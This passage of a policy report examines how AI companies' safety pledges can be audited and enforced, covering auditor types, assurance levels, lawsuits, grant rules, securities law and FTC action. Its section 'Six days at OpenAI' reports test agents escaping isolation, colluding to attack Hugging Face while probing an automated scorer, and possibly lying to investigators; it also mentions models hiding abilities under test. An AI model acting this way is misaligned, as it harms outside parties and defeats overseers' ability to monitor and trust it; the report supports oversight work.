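| AI evaluation firms, such as Apollo Research | High | Low | Medium |
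| Management consultants | Low | Low | High |
| AI audit firms | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Security audit firms | Low | Medium | High |
| Law firms | Low | Medium | Medium |

No firm scores well on all three, so Homewood and colleagues favour teams of firms, such as an accounting firm that subcontracts to an evaluation firm. One drawback is that it is less clear who is responsible when several firms share a conclusion.

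The evidence comes in four tiers. Structural evidence, such as organisation charts and board minutes, describes how the company intends to govern itself. Procedural evidence, such as approval emails and internal reports, lets the reviewer confirm that a process exists. Operational evidence comes from interviewing staff, sitting in on meetings or following a piece of work from start to finish. Technical evidence, such as logs and test results, comes from the models and the systems around them. Each tier supports firmer conclusions than the one before, but generally exposes more sensitive information.

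Reviewers can grade the framework as written, but vague wording leaves much to their judgement. The alternative is to break each promise down into controls, which are specific actions that somebody can check. Suppose a company promises to keep a model's safety case (a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the model is safe) accurate after release. Homewood and colleagues suggest controls such as these:

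- Two named employees monitor the safety case.
- The on-call engineer has a procedure for escalating incidents.
- Staff review the possible threats every quarter.
- The team meets to check the safety case after each release.

The reviewer tests a random selection of the controls, for example by asking for the minutes of the last meeting. This is almost as easy as checking whether USAID received a plan by August. But the company normally writes the controls itself or pays a firm to write them, and it could choose undemanding ones, as IFC's management can in an action plan. A control could also be implemented but not effective, for example if a team held every meeting but overlooked every problem.

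Homewood and colleagues combine these choices into three packages:

| | Minimalist | More ambitious | Comprehensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer | Accounting firm | Accounting firm and evaluation firm | Accounting firm and several specialists |
| Evidence | Structural | Structural and procedural, with staff interviews | All four tiers |
| Criterion | The framework as written | A limited set of controls | A detailed set of controls |
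| What the public learns | That a review took place | The overall result | A summary report |
| If the company fails | No delay to its plans | Some actions wait until it complies in a few key areas | Some actions wait until it complies in more areas |
| Timing | When the company chooses | Every 12 months | Every 12 months |

They consider the first two packages feasible for leading companies that have never had such a review. Under the minimalist package, accountants would read the organisation chart and the board minutes, and the company would announce that the review had taken place. This could be useful to a board and would get staff used to answering an outsider's questions, but the public would learn almost nothing. Even under the comprehensive package, the public would see only a summary, whereas WWF published its panel's report in full.

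### Four levels of assurance

Readers of any audit also need to know how thoroughly the auditor checked. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which extend the distinction accountants make between limited and reasonable assurance. Several of its authors work for organisations that test or insure AI systems and might gain from a larger market for audits.

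| Level | Duration | Access the auditor needs | What the auditor could conclude | What the auditor could still miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of one system, with safety filters on and off; some internal documents; written statements from the company | Standard tests revealed no dangerous ability | Differences between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment | $300,000–$600,000 |
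| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Some of the model's internal workings; samples of logs; computing records; decision records; interviews across departments | Staff followed the procedures in the areas examined | Problems outside the sample; secret training; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | All models, relevant staff and decisions; training data; continuous monitoring | The company trained no undisclosed model above an agreed size | Compromised monitoring tools; collusion between several parties | Several million dollars a year |
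| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | All of this, plus tamper-evident logs, hardware checks and inspections at short notice by several teams | The company complied, even if it was trying to cheat | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of | Several million dollars a year |

The paper describes the costs as highly uncertain. It recommends AAL-1 as a minimum for companies with advanced models and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading few. In January 2026 it projected that AAL-2 would become practical by the middle of the year if companies and auditors invested in common methods and ways to protect secrets. It estimated that AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, but only with significant investment soon.

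Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that work at AAL-1 would not qualify as an audit under some standards in other fields. Their example of a conclusion at this level is that auditors with three weeks of access found no evidence that a system could reliably help with novel cyberattacks. A company that left the three-week limit out of a press release would greatly overstate the auditors' conclusion.

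An auditor can also draw a wrong conclusion about a whole company from a correct finding about one part of it, which Brundage and colleagues call an abstraction error. A company's public model may be the best behaved of the many it runs. The company may loosen a filter a week after the audit. A model that seems safe in conversation may become dangerous when the company connects it to other tools. A company may guard its public service well but leave the model's weights vulnerable to theft. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to examine the whole company and to state which assumptions a conclusion depends on, so that the conclusion no longer applies if an assumption stops being true.

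They also say that when a company withholds evidence without a good reason, the auditor should draw an adverse inference, as financial auditors sometimes do. This is fairer than the zeros in the public scorecards, because the company has refused to provide a particular document that the auditor asked for.

### One pledge at AAL-2

Google's promise to run new evaluations when an update materially increases a model's performance is a good candidate for an audit. Checking a whole year of updates would be a much bigger job than settling the dispute over Deep Think. Based on the methods that Brundage and colleagues list for AAL-2, an auditor might need the following:

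| What to establish | Documents | Interviews | Tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which updates were material | A list of all model versions, including internal ones; computing records; the rule staff use to define "material" | Staff who decide when an update needs new evaluations | Compare performance before and after a sample of updates |
| Whether staff ran the evaluations in time | Dated results, test logs and release checklists | Staff who ran the evaluations | Repeat a sample of them and look for signs that the model hid its abilities |
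| Whether the results affected the release | Decision records, escalation logs and any exceptions | Product managers and safety staff, separately | Follow one update from its first test to its approval |
| Whether Google released the model it had tested | Version and configuration records | Engineers responsible for the release | Compare statistical patterns in the output of the tested and released models |

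The auditor and Google would have to agree in advance on what counts as a material increase, such as a ten-point gain on any of several named tests. If the auditor chose that threshold after seeing the results, Google could object that the criterion was new, as IFC's management did in the Cambodian case.

Sampling limits what the auditor can conclude. Suppose Google made 40 material updates in a year and skipped the evaluations for four of them (both figures are invented). If the auditor checks ten updates at random, the probability of missing all four failures is:

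(30 × 29 × 28 × 27) / (40 × 39 × 38 × 37) ≈ 0.30

The auditor would therefore have about a 70 per cent chance of finding at least one failure. Checking 20 updates would raise that to about 95 per cent. But these calculations assume the list of 40 is complete. At AAL-1, the auditor would largely have to trust Google's list. At AAL-2, the auditor could compare the list with computing records, but might still miss a deliberately hidden update.

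### Six days at OpenAI

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI asked two outside organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to examine the agents' behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the terms of the work as well as the findings.

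Two people from METR and one from Redwood spent six days on OpenAI's premises over three visits. METR took no payment, in line with its usual policy, but accepted roughly $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models. The investigators received more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged, and about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning. They also spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers.

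At first the investigators had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. They told OpenAI that this left gaps, and OpenAI gave them 1,196 transcripts from a broader search, some of which they already had. They then traced 100 randomly chosen messages back to the agents that had written them, and estimated from this that the agents in their dataset were responsible for well over 95 per cent of the relevant activity. The investigators checked for themselves whether the evidence was complete, which is more than an auditor would normally do at AAL-1.

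OpenAI chose the period the investigators could examine, 26 June to 13 July, though almost all the transcripts date from 7 July or later. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) gives only the shorter period. The terms excluded earlier incidents during training, the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own systems, and OpenAI's plans to prevent a repeat. OpenAI could also redact anything that was not already public, apart from the general scope and terms. It allowed the investigators to publish 30 verbatim extracts from the agents' reasoning, while their private report contained more than 100. It also removed some details of how it had trained and used the main model. METR stated that nothing else OpenAI redacted was important to METR's conclusions. Readers cannot check this statement, so they have to rely on METR's reputation.

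The investigators concluded that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another had communicated, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. The agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how an automated scorer would grade them. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, written in the weeks before the investigators reported, instead cited OpenAI as saying that the agents wanted to steal the answers to a test. Outsiders could hardly have corrected this account without the transcripts.

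METR acknowledges that its three reviewers could not read all the transcripts, so they relied heavily on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack. The reviewers found errors in the agents' analysis and could not rule out that the agents had lied to them. Even an investigator who takes no fee depends on companies for access, and METR wrote that awareness of the risk of discouraging other companies from inviting outsiders in had influenced some decisions about wording and redactions. It stands by its conclusions.

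The investigation covered seven questions about the agents and the test, but none about OpenAI's safety framework, so it was not a compliance review. A compliance reviewer might have started with why OpenAI took about a week to discover the attack, then looked up what monitoring OpenAI had promised, who was responsible for it and what they did with the early warnings. According to Forlini, OpenAI admitted in its own report that some signals could have led to an earlier response, but left out the instructions its researchers gave the agents. METR's report partly fills that gap by describing them. OpenAI hired outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, to validate its key findings. METR did not see OpenAI's report before publication and did not check its claims.

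The incident also shows how an abstraction error could occur. About 95 per cent of the agents involved ran on an internal prototype that OpenAI never intended to release, so an auditor who examined only OpenAI's public products would have missed it.

By May 2025, Anthropic held a certificate for ISO 27001, an information security standard, and OpenAI had committed to outside audits of its security controls, according to Homewood and colleagues. Such audits can be rigorous, but they show little about whether a company tested a model before releasing it. Anthropic and G42, a technology company in the United Arab Emirates, had also promised by then to commission compliance reviews of their frameworks. By October 2026, METR was investigating incidents in which Anthropic's models had entered other organisations' systems, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*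 in Tom's Guide.

### Evaluators who stay

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to embed independent evaluators in the company, and OpenAI soon made a similar promise. Anthropic said its evaluators would have access comparable to an employee's, so they could observe training, talk to staff and see how the company builds and releases models. In principle, their reviews could reach AAL-2 or begin to approach AAL-3.

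Anthropic chose Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting company Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator. Anthropic will pay for the work, and Anthropic and Accenture have run a joint business group since announcing a partnership in December 2025. According to Tom's Guide, a group of evaluators argued in an open letter that nobody in this role should have other significant business with the company under review. The joint business would be hard to reconcile with that standard, though it does not prove that Faculty will be lenient. Anthropic was also discussing trials with non-profits that would fund the work themselves.

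Control over publication was harder to settle. Amodei had said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". But Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cites two people familiar with the talks who said both companies were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish as late as 5 October. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before would control their methods, conclusions and publications, but that it reserved the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said that it wanted only to redact confidential information, not to approve whole reports, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

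Anthropic's distinction would be reasonable for checking that a new firm does not accidentally reveal a secret. A right to approve the whole report goes much further, because the company could also block criticism. OpenAI's approach resembles the terms METR accepted in August, under which readers at least learned where the important gaps were.

The White House accord calls for an external auditor or evaluator to assess whether controls, monitoring and detection at each of the six signatories are "operating as intended", according to The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). The auditor's reports will go to the board committee, and the auditor clause does not mention publishing them.

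The phrase "as intended" largely lets the company set the standard it is audited against. If a company intends its monitoring system to flag attacks within a week, and the system does, the auditor could give a favourable opinion without considering whether the company had broken a promise in its safety framework to delay a release. The clause still covers more than model testing does, since a company could not satisfy it just by having an outsider question its latest chatbot.

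By December, these plans were still at an early stage. Anthropic had named Faculty in September, but the details of access and reporting were unsettled. OpenAI said in October that it was finalising contracts with outside assessors, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). The accord's signatories had until the end of December to hire their auditors, so some had probably not hired them yet.

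### Making audits a legal duty

The signatories acknowledged in the accord that it might make sense to turn its steps into law. Some state legislation moves in that direction. Illinois SB 315 would make audits annual from 2028, while California's SB 813 and AB 1405 deal with the organisations that verify or audit AI systems. A fixed yearly audit would prevent a company from waiting until the results were likely to be favourable, and rules for auditors would make it harder to hire a lenient one.

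A government could also do these reviews itself. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) discusses a proposed US framework that relies on private assessors, and argues that government assessors could be faster and more independent because there are only about five leading companies to cover. The framework would also require the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation to evaluate models before release. But the centre could not block a release, and a company could go ahead if the centre missed its deadline. Even an independent public evaluator would therefore provide little protection if it had too few staff to meet its deadlines.

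### Secrets, skills and money

The companies' most serious objection is about security: an auditor who learns how a company protects its model weights could leak the information or store it carelessly. Homewood and colleagues cite a study that counted 247 security incidents involving third parties at public companies between 2000 and 2020, although the figure does not show how many involved auditors. They reply that banks and cloud companies manage this risk with secure reading rooms, logs of every file a reviewer opens, and limits on what each reviewer can see. Newer technical methods may also help. According to Brundage and colleagues, the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic have tried one that protects both the model and the evaluator's tests, but only on small systems that were not in commercial use.

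The objection is strong for AAL-3, where auditors need access to the models themselves, but much weaker for many of the documents in a compliance review. Homewood and colleagues rate descriptions of internal processes as low in confidentiality, and logs and test results as high. A dated release checklist would help a competitor very little. But some evidence is both commercially valuable and important for judging risk. A person with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters that this overlap can lead to arguments and redactions.

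Measures to protect secrets can make other problems worse. Reuters reports that the companies were discussing whether to have their own employees observe evaluators, and whether to bar evaluators from working at two companies at once. Staff may speak less freely if a colleague is listening. A ban on working for two companies would make qualified evaluators even scarcer and leave each of them more dependent on one client. Brundage and colleagues want auditors at AAL-2 to have several sources of income to avoid such dependence.

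They also propose publishing financial relationships, requiring a waiting period before people move between auditors and AI companies, and, at AAL-3, having someone other than the company pay for the audit. A small evaluation firm with one very large customer could face the same pressure as the engineers at Brumadinho. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that the field still needs a workable way to pay for evaluations. METR avoids part of the problem by refusing fees, but donations probably could not support continuous audits at every leading company.

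Employees also need protection, because an auditor with full access to documents may still need somebody to explain what the documents leave out. In October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it described as breaches of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they lost their jobs because of how they communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed a related claim by Balesni that colleagues were now afraid to talk to third parties. Staff who believe Balesni's account may say less in an interview, whatever the reason for the dismissals. Homewood and colleagues recommend private interviews, whistleblower protection and clear rules on what employees may tell a reviewer. An embedded evaluator would need such rules from the first day.

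This work also has no settled standard. The accord's signatories plan to meet regularly to develop standards for themselves, Business Standard reports. Brundage and colleagues would prefer a separate non-profit body that can withdraw an auditor's accreditation and whose standards need government approval. It would resemble the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which supervises the auditors of listed companies in the United States. Setting one up could take years, but auditors can check the more precise promises without a new standard, for example by comparing the date of a test with the date of a release. For vaguer promises, Homewood and colleagues suggest that reviewers list the ones they could not test, which would give the company a reason to rewrite them before the next review.

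## Who can enforce a commitment and what must be disclosed

Auditors who find that an organisation has broken a safeguard commitment can rarely make it pay compensation or change its conduct. A claimant who goes to court must have legal standing, which is the right to bring that particular claim. In US federal courts, this means showing a concrete injury that the defendant caused and that the court can remedy. The claimant also needs a law or contract that covers the complaint. Safeguard cases often fail on one of these requirements before the judge considers whether the organisation kept its commitment.

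### The villagers who sued IFC

In 2008, IFC agreed to lend $450 million for the Tata Mundra coal-fired power plant in the Indian state of Gujarat. The loan agreement required the plant's owner to follow an environmental and social plan, and let IFC withdraw its support if the owner did not. A CAO report later criticised IFC's supervision. In 2015, farmers, fishermen and a village near the plant relied on that report when they sued IFC in Washington for negligence and breach of contract, among other claims. They alleged environmental destruction, lost livelihoods, damage to their property and risks to their health.

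The case, *Jam v. IFC*, depended on whether IFC was immune from the lawsuit. A 1945 US law gives international organisations the same immunity from lawsuits as foreign governments. Foreign governments then had almost complete immunity, but since 1976 people have been able to sue them in US courts over some commercial activities. The lower courts applied the older, broader immunity and dismissed the case. In February 2019, the Supreme Court reversed them and held that IFC has only the immunity that foreign governments have today (U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, 2020).

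The villagers then had to fit their case into the exception for commercial activity. According to Jones Day's *DC Circuit Holds International Finance Corporation Immune From Suit* (2021), the exception covers suits "based upon" commercial activity in the United States, or upon acts there connected with commercial activity abroad. To decide what a suit is based upon, judges look for its "gravamen", the conduct that actually injured the claimant. In 2015, the Supreme Court applied this test to the case of a woman who bought a European rail pass in the United States and fell onto the tracks at an Austrian station. The gravamen was the accident in Austria, so buying the pass in the United States did not entitle her to sue the Austrian railway in American courts.

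The villagers argued that IFC had made the important decisions in the United States. Judge Bates (2020), in *Jam et al v. International Finance Corporation*, disagreed and dismissed the case again. The appeal court upheld his decision in July 2021, with Judge Rogers (2021) writing that the core of the complaint was "injurious activity that occurred in India". In 2022, the Supreme Court declined to hear the case a second time.

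No court decided whether IFC had been negligent. Later decisions left people harmed by development projects with little they could use from the 2019 ruling, which had looked like a breakthrough for them. A development bank usually approves and supervises a loan from its headquarters, while the damage happens near the project. If all the bank did in the United States was provide the money, its immunity will normally hold.

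Villagers can instead sue the plant's owner in their own country. They would have to prove that the plant polluted their land or water and that this caused their losses, and they could win compensation or an order to stop. They can also complain to CAO if their case is eligible. But under its 2021 policy, CAO does not intend its reports for use in court, and the policy does not waive IFC's immunity. Claimants can still quote a published report, as the villagers in Gujarat did, but they would need further evidence to win because a breach of IFC's own policies is not automatically negligence.

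### People harmed by AI

AI companies have no comparable immunity, but they made their pledges to the White House or the public, and no contract gives people harmed by AI the right to enforce them. An injured person would normally sue for compensation on the grounds of negligence or a defective product. They would have to prove that the company failed to take reasonable care, or that its product was unsafe, and that this caused the injury. A pledge can help show which precautions the company considered reasonable.

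Families have already brought such cases against OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT contributed to psychological crises and suicides, according to TheWrap's *OpenAI Sued by 8 States Over ChatGPT Safety Concerns*. The families do not need to show that OpenAI broke its safety framework, so a court could rule against the company without considering whether it had followed the framework.

Suing over a disaster is harder before it has happened. On 12 November 2026, four non-profit groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business in San Francisco to block the development of new models (CBS News' *Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers can't control their own tech*). They claim under California's Unfair Competition Law that the companies' practices threaten public health, safety and property (plaintiffs' announcement in Orlando Advocate's *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark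 Lawsuit to Stop Development of Advanced AI*).

That law lets private claimants sue only if they have lost money or property because of the practice. The groups say they had to divert resources from other work to deal with the dangers of AI, according to Head Topics' *Advocacy groups sue Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX*. That argument has some support in a 2023 ruling by California's Supreme Court, which accepted that an advocacy group can have standing if it spends staff time countering a practice that threatens its mission, as long as it did not spend that time preparing the lawsuit. Even with standing, the groups would have to persuade a judge that existing law makes frontier development unlawful and that a court should freeze the work of five companies.

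The groups cite executives' warnings about catastrophe to help prove that the companies know their systems are dangerous, not to enforce a pledge. This could make other executives less candid in public, though a court may also find it hard to ignore a danger that the defendants themselves have described.

### Governments that pay

A public funder has the simplest remedy because it controls the money. Under US federal grant rules, if a recipient breaks the terms of an award, the agency can withhold payments, refuse to cover particular costs, suspend or end the award, or seek to exclude the recipient from future funding. The agency has to show that the recipient broke a term, but not that anyone was harmed. The Interior Department withheld $12.3 million from conservation organisations. But suspending an award for ranger patrols may also stop the human rights training that the same award pays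 for.

If a recipient has lied to get paid, the government can also sue under the False Claims Act, which covers anyone who knowingly submits a false claim for federal money. "Knowingly" includes reckless disregard for the truth. The government can recover three times its loss plus a penalty for each false claim. An insider can bring the case on the government's behalf and keep a share of the proceeds, typically 15 to 30 per cent. A field officer who knew that a charity had invoiced for training that never took place would therefore have a legal route and a financial reason to report it.

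The Supreme Court set out the main test for broken conditions in *Universal Health Services v. Escobar* (2016). A teenager had died after treatment at a Massachusetts mental health clinic, and her parents learned that many staff lacked the required licences or supervision. The clinic had billed Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes, using codes that implied qualified staff. The court held that a bill can be fraudulent if it makes specific claims about a service but leaves out a breach of the rules that makes those claims misleading.

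The breach must also be material, meaning that it would naturally tend to influence the government's decision to pay. The court called this test demanding, and a contract that describes every requirement as a condition of payment does little to meet it. If officials regularly refuse to pay over a certain kind of breach, that suggests it is material. If they pay in full despite knowing about the breach, that is very strong evidence that it is not.

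The late safeguards plans that GAO found would make a weak case under this test. USAID knew when a plan was overdue, and if it kept paying the partner's invoices, the partner could argue that the plan was not material. RTI could add that it honestly misunderstood the requirement. A funder that tolerates missed deadlines may therefore weaken the government's position in court as well as its own influence over the partner. False invoices for training would make a much stronger case. USAID's closure would not prevent a suit, because the Justice Department sues on behalf of the United States, but former USAID staff might be hard to find as witnesses.

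The False Claims Act does not cover the AI pledges to the White House, since the companies asked for no payment in return. President Trump described the 2026 accord as "morally" binding, according to The Pulse of NH's *FTC opens probe into safety of AI, including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026). But if a company sells its models to the government under a contract that requires certain safety tests, and sends an invoice knowing that it skipped them, the government could suspend the contract and possibly sue for fraud. In a similar case in 2024, Pennsylvania State University agreed to pay $1.25 million to settle allegations that it had failed to meet cybersecurity requirements in its defence and space contracts. A government that wants an enforceable AI pledge could therefore write it into a purchase contract.

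### Donors and attorneys general

A donor usually has fewer rights than a government agency. Suppose a donor gives a conservation charity money specifically for a complaints office, and the charity spends it on patrol vehicles. In many US states, only the attorney general can sue, unless the donor reserved the right to sue in the gift agreement. The Connecticut Supreme Court applied this rule in 1997 to a foundation that had funded scholarships in health-related subjects at the University of Bridgeport. The university had closed its nursing school, but the court held that the foundation had no standing to sue over how its money was used. A donor with standing has to prove the restriction and the breach. A court can then order the charity to spend the money as agreed or, in some cases, return it.

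*Musk v. OpenAI* is the most prominent attempt by a donor to enforce an AI developer's founding promises. Elon Musk helped found OpenAI as a non-profit in 2015 and gave it $38 million in early funding (International Business Times' *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026)). He claimed that OpenAI and its leaders had betrayed the organization's charitable purpose by creating a for-profit business, and that Microsoft had taken part. He wanted $150 billion in damages, the removal of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and the reversal of the company's 2025 restructuring.

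On 18 May 2026, a jury in Oakland took less than two hours to find that Musk had sued OpenAI too late. The verdict was advisory, but the judge adopted it at once. Musk had three years to sue for breach of charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment, according to The Free Press Journal's *'The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits'*. He sued in 2024, so the cut-off dates for his claims fell between August 2021 and August 2022. Musk said that he had understood the full extent of the change at OpenAI only in 2023. OpenAI replied that he should have known much earlier because he had been so close to the organisation.

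The verdict does not establish that OpenAI kept its promises. Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeal court for the western states. The Ninth Circuit appeal that International Business Times reported in July was in a separate trade secrets case brought by his company xAI. OpenAI moved away from its original structure in stages, and the verdict is a warning that donors who wait to see how such a change turns out may lose the right to challenge it. The time limit may start sooner for well-informed donors because they could see what was happening.

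State attorneys general can enforce a charity's commitments without having given money or suffered an injury, because they supervise charities on the public's behalf. In California, they have ten years to bring many claims about charitable assets. In October 2025, the attorneys general of California and Delaware allowed OpenAI's restructuring to proceed on conditions. OpenAI's non-profit kept the power to appoint the company's board, its safety committee kept the power to stop a release, and directors agreed to consider only the company's mission when deciding on safety and security. These commitments resemble many voluntary AI pledges, but OpenAI made them to officials who could otherwise have tried to block the restructuring, which gave those officials some of the influence that a funder has before it pays out a loan.

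### When investors can sue over a safety claim

Investors who hold a contract with a precise target have the easiest case. Enel's bondholders only needed the reported emissions figure to receive their extra interest. A shareholder who sues for fraud has to prove much more:

- The company made a false or misleading statement about something that would matter to a reasonable investor.
- It knew the statement was false or was reckless about whether it was true.
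- The shareholder relied on the statement, which courts often presume if the shares trade on an efficient market.
- The share price fell when the truth came out.

The remedy is money for the loss on the shares, and the company does not have to make the project safer.

Courts often dismiss cases over general statements of good conduct, which lawyers call "puffery". In *Singh v. Cigna* (2019), a US health insurer had described its policies for complying with the law and its commitment to integrity, and investors sued after regulators found serious failures in its plans. The appeal court in New York held that no reasonable investor would have taken such generic statements as an assurance that the company was complying with every rule.

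Statements of specific fact, by contrast, have led to settlements. After an explosion killed 29 miners in West Virginia in 2010, investors in Massey Energy, which owned the mine, alleged that the company had published false accident rates while praising its own safety record. A federal judge allowed the case to continue, and it later settled for $265 million. The SEC's settlement with Vale also concerned specific statements about dams that auditors had certified as stable.

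By the same reasoning, an investor would have little legal recourse over an AI company's statement that it is "committed to responsible development". If the company said it had completed every test in its safety framework before releasing a model, but managers knew it had skipped two, the statement would be specific and false. The investor would still have to show that the statement affected the share price. If the market rewards faster releases and ignores the missing tests, shareholders may have no loss to recover.

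Securities cases about AI are becoming more common, but they mostly concern money and performance. Legal 500's *When AI Hype Meets The Courtroom* (2026) reports that Cornerstone Research counted 16 AI-related class actions in 2025 and 15 in the first half of 2026. Investors sued Apple over claims about a smarter version of its assistant Siri, and the computing company CoreWeave over its ability to meet demand. Torys' *AI Washing Litigation* (2026) describes similar claims about companies that exaggerate their use of AI, and notes that courts may struggle to distinguish statements that were misleading when made from predictions that did not come true. AI companies' safety promises often mix statements about the present, such as the tests a company runs now, with predictions, such as the safeguards it expects to have next year.

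### Anthropic's prospectus

Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public on 26 October 2026. Buyers in a public offering get stronger protection than other shareholders, because they can generally hold the company liable for a false statement of an important fact in the registration document without proving that it meant to mislead them. Companies therefore have a strong incentive to describe their risks fully and promise little.

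Anthropic's IPO filing devotes 93 of its 335 pages to risks (Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*). Anthropic warns that its models could develop too quickly for it to put adequate safety measures in place. It says it regularly makes judgement calls about whether a model is safe enough to release, and cannot guarantee that its safeguards will be adequate (NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*). In an earlier draft, it acknowledged that models may recognise when they are being tested, which limits what the tests can show (Wang and Soni, 2026, *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing*). It also expects that people may sue it over harm its models cause (CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*).

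These warnings inform the public, but they also protect the company. An investor who has read that the safeguards may fail would find it hard to claim deception when they do. But in 2021, the Ninth Circuit let investors proceed with a case against Alphabet, Google's parent company, which had reported no material change in its risks even though it had discovered a flaw that exposed users' private data. Similarly, a company that warns its models "could" break into other systems may mislead investors if it knows they already have and does not disclose it.

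Anthropic's IPO filing is mainly meant to inform investors, and it can omit many facts that matter to other people. Wang and Soni report that the draft did not give Anthropic's spending on safety research. In the Fortune article *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors* (2026), Bhaskar Chakravorti argues more broadly that AI companies need a second prospectus covering the risks to everyone else. The cover page of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) also states that the SEC has not passed judgement on the filing's accuracy or adequacy.

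Anthropic is a public benefit corporation under Delaware law, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people affected by its conduct, and its stated purpose of responsibly developing AI for humanity's long-term benefit. Only shareholders, not the other people affected, can sue to enforce this duty. In a listed company, they must hold at least 2 per cent of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. A pension fund could easily meet that condition, but it would then have to overcome the wide discretion that Delaware courts give to directors who are informed and have no conflict of interest. If it succeeded, a court could order the directors to change course.

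Shareholders could not expect to replace those directors easily. The founders' special share carries 50.1 per cent of the vote on ordinary matters, and a separate trust generally elects a majority of the board. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Zvi Mowshowitz points out that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. He sees the trust as serving good governance more than AI safety.

### Deceptive claims and the FTC investigation

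A regulator can act on a false safety claim without owning shares or suffering an injury. Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits unfair or deceptive practices in commerce. To show deception, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) must prove that a company said or omitted something in a way likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably. The claim or omission must also be material, meaning it would probably affect what people buy or do. The FTC does not have to prove that the company intended to deceive anyone or that a consumer lost money.

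A company in a funded project might sell furniture as "sustainably logged" while its supplier clears protected forest. The FTC could order the company to stop making the claim, but that order would not enforce the lender's covenant or compensate people who live near the forest.

The FTC has long applied the same rule to privacy policies. No general federal law made companies publish them, but a company that promises not to share people's data and then shares it anyway has deceived its users. A first offence usually leads to an order, often lasting 20 years, and breaking that order can bring civil penalties. Facebook paid $5 billion in 2019 to settle charges that it had broken a 2012 order about its privacy promises. An AI company that misdescribed its safety tests might therefore pay nothing the first time but face much closer supervision afterwards.

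On 30 September 2026, the FTC confirmed that it was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies over possible risks to consumers. The investigation had begun during the summer, according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*. As of 1 October, the FTC had not said whether it had found any violation or what action might follow (Keith, 2026, *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks*).

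Two weeks later, *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026, Axios) reported that the FTC had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic. An FTC spokesperson confirmed this to CBS News. Each subpoena ran to more than 50 pages, according to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic subpoenaed by FTC over AI safety incidents and consumer harms*. The FTC asked for documents about security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies. Axios' source said the agency also planned to question senior executives and send demands to other AI companies later (Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*).

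The request for both marketing materials and safety records matters because the FTC can look for deception by comparing what a company said with what it did. The records let it check claims that people who compile public scorecards have to take on trust. It is less certain that breaking a safety framework would count as deceptive. Few people read one before they subscribe to a chatbot, so a company could argue that the breach made no difference to them. The FTC would have an easier case if the company had repeated the promise in advertisements or in sales material for business customers.

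States can sue under their own consumer laws. On 14 October 2026, the attorneys general of Iowa, Kansas, Nebraska, West Virginia, Arkansas, Arizona, Idaho and Montana sued OpenAI separately in their state courts. They allege, among other things, that it misled users about the adequacy of its safety testing, according to Outlook India's *Eight US States Sue OpenAI Over ChatGPT's Child Safety Failures*. Florida had sued OpenAI in June (The Free Press Journal's *Eight US States Sue OpenAI, Say ChatGPT Is 'Hurting Kids'*).

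The states want civil penalties and court orders against misleading claims, and some want OpenAI to delete data it allegedly collected unlawfully from children (Mint's *Did Sam Altman put profits before safety?* (2026)). TheWrap reports that Arkansas also wants to restrict advanced AI testing and the development of self-improving models until OpenAI has better safeguards. OpenAI defends its protections for young people and says it continues to improve them.

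These are only allegations, but they show which safety claims are easiest to enforce. A parent may well choose a chatbot because its maker says it is suitable for teenagers, so that claim is plainly material. The states also cite AI agents that hacked other companies (Fortune, *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'*, 2026), but it is less obvious how those attacks misled someone using ChatGPT at home.

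### What the law makes AI companies disclose

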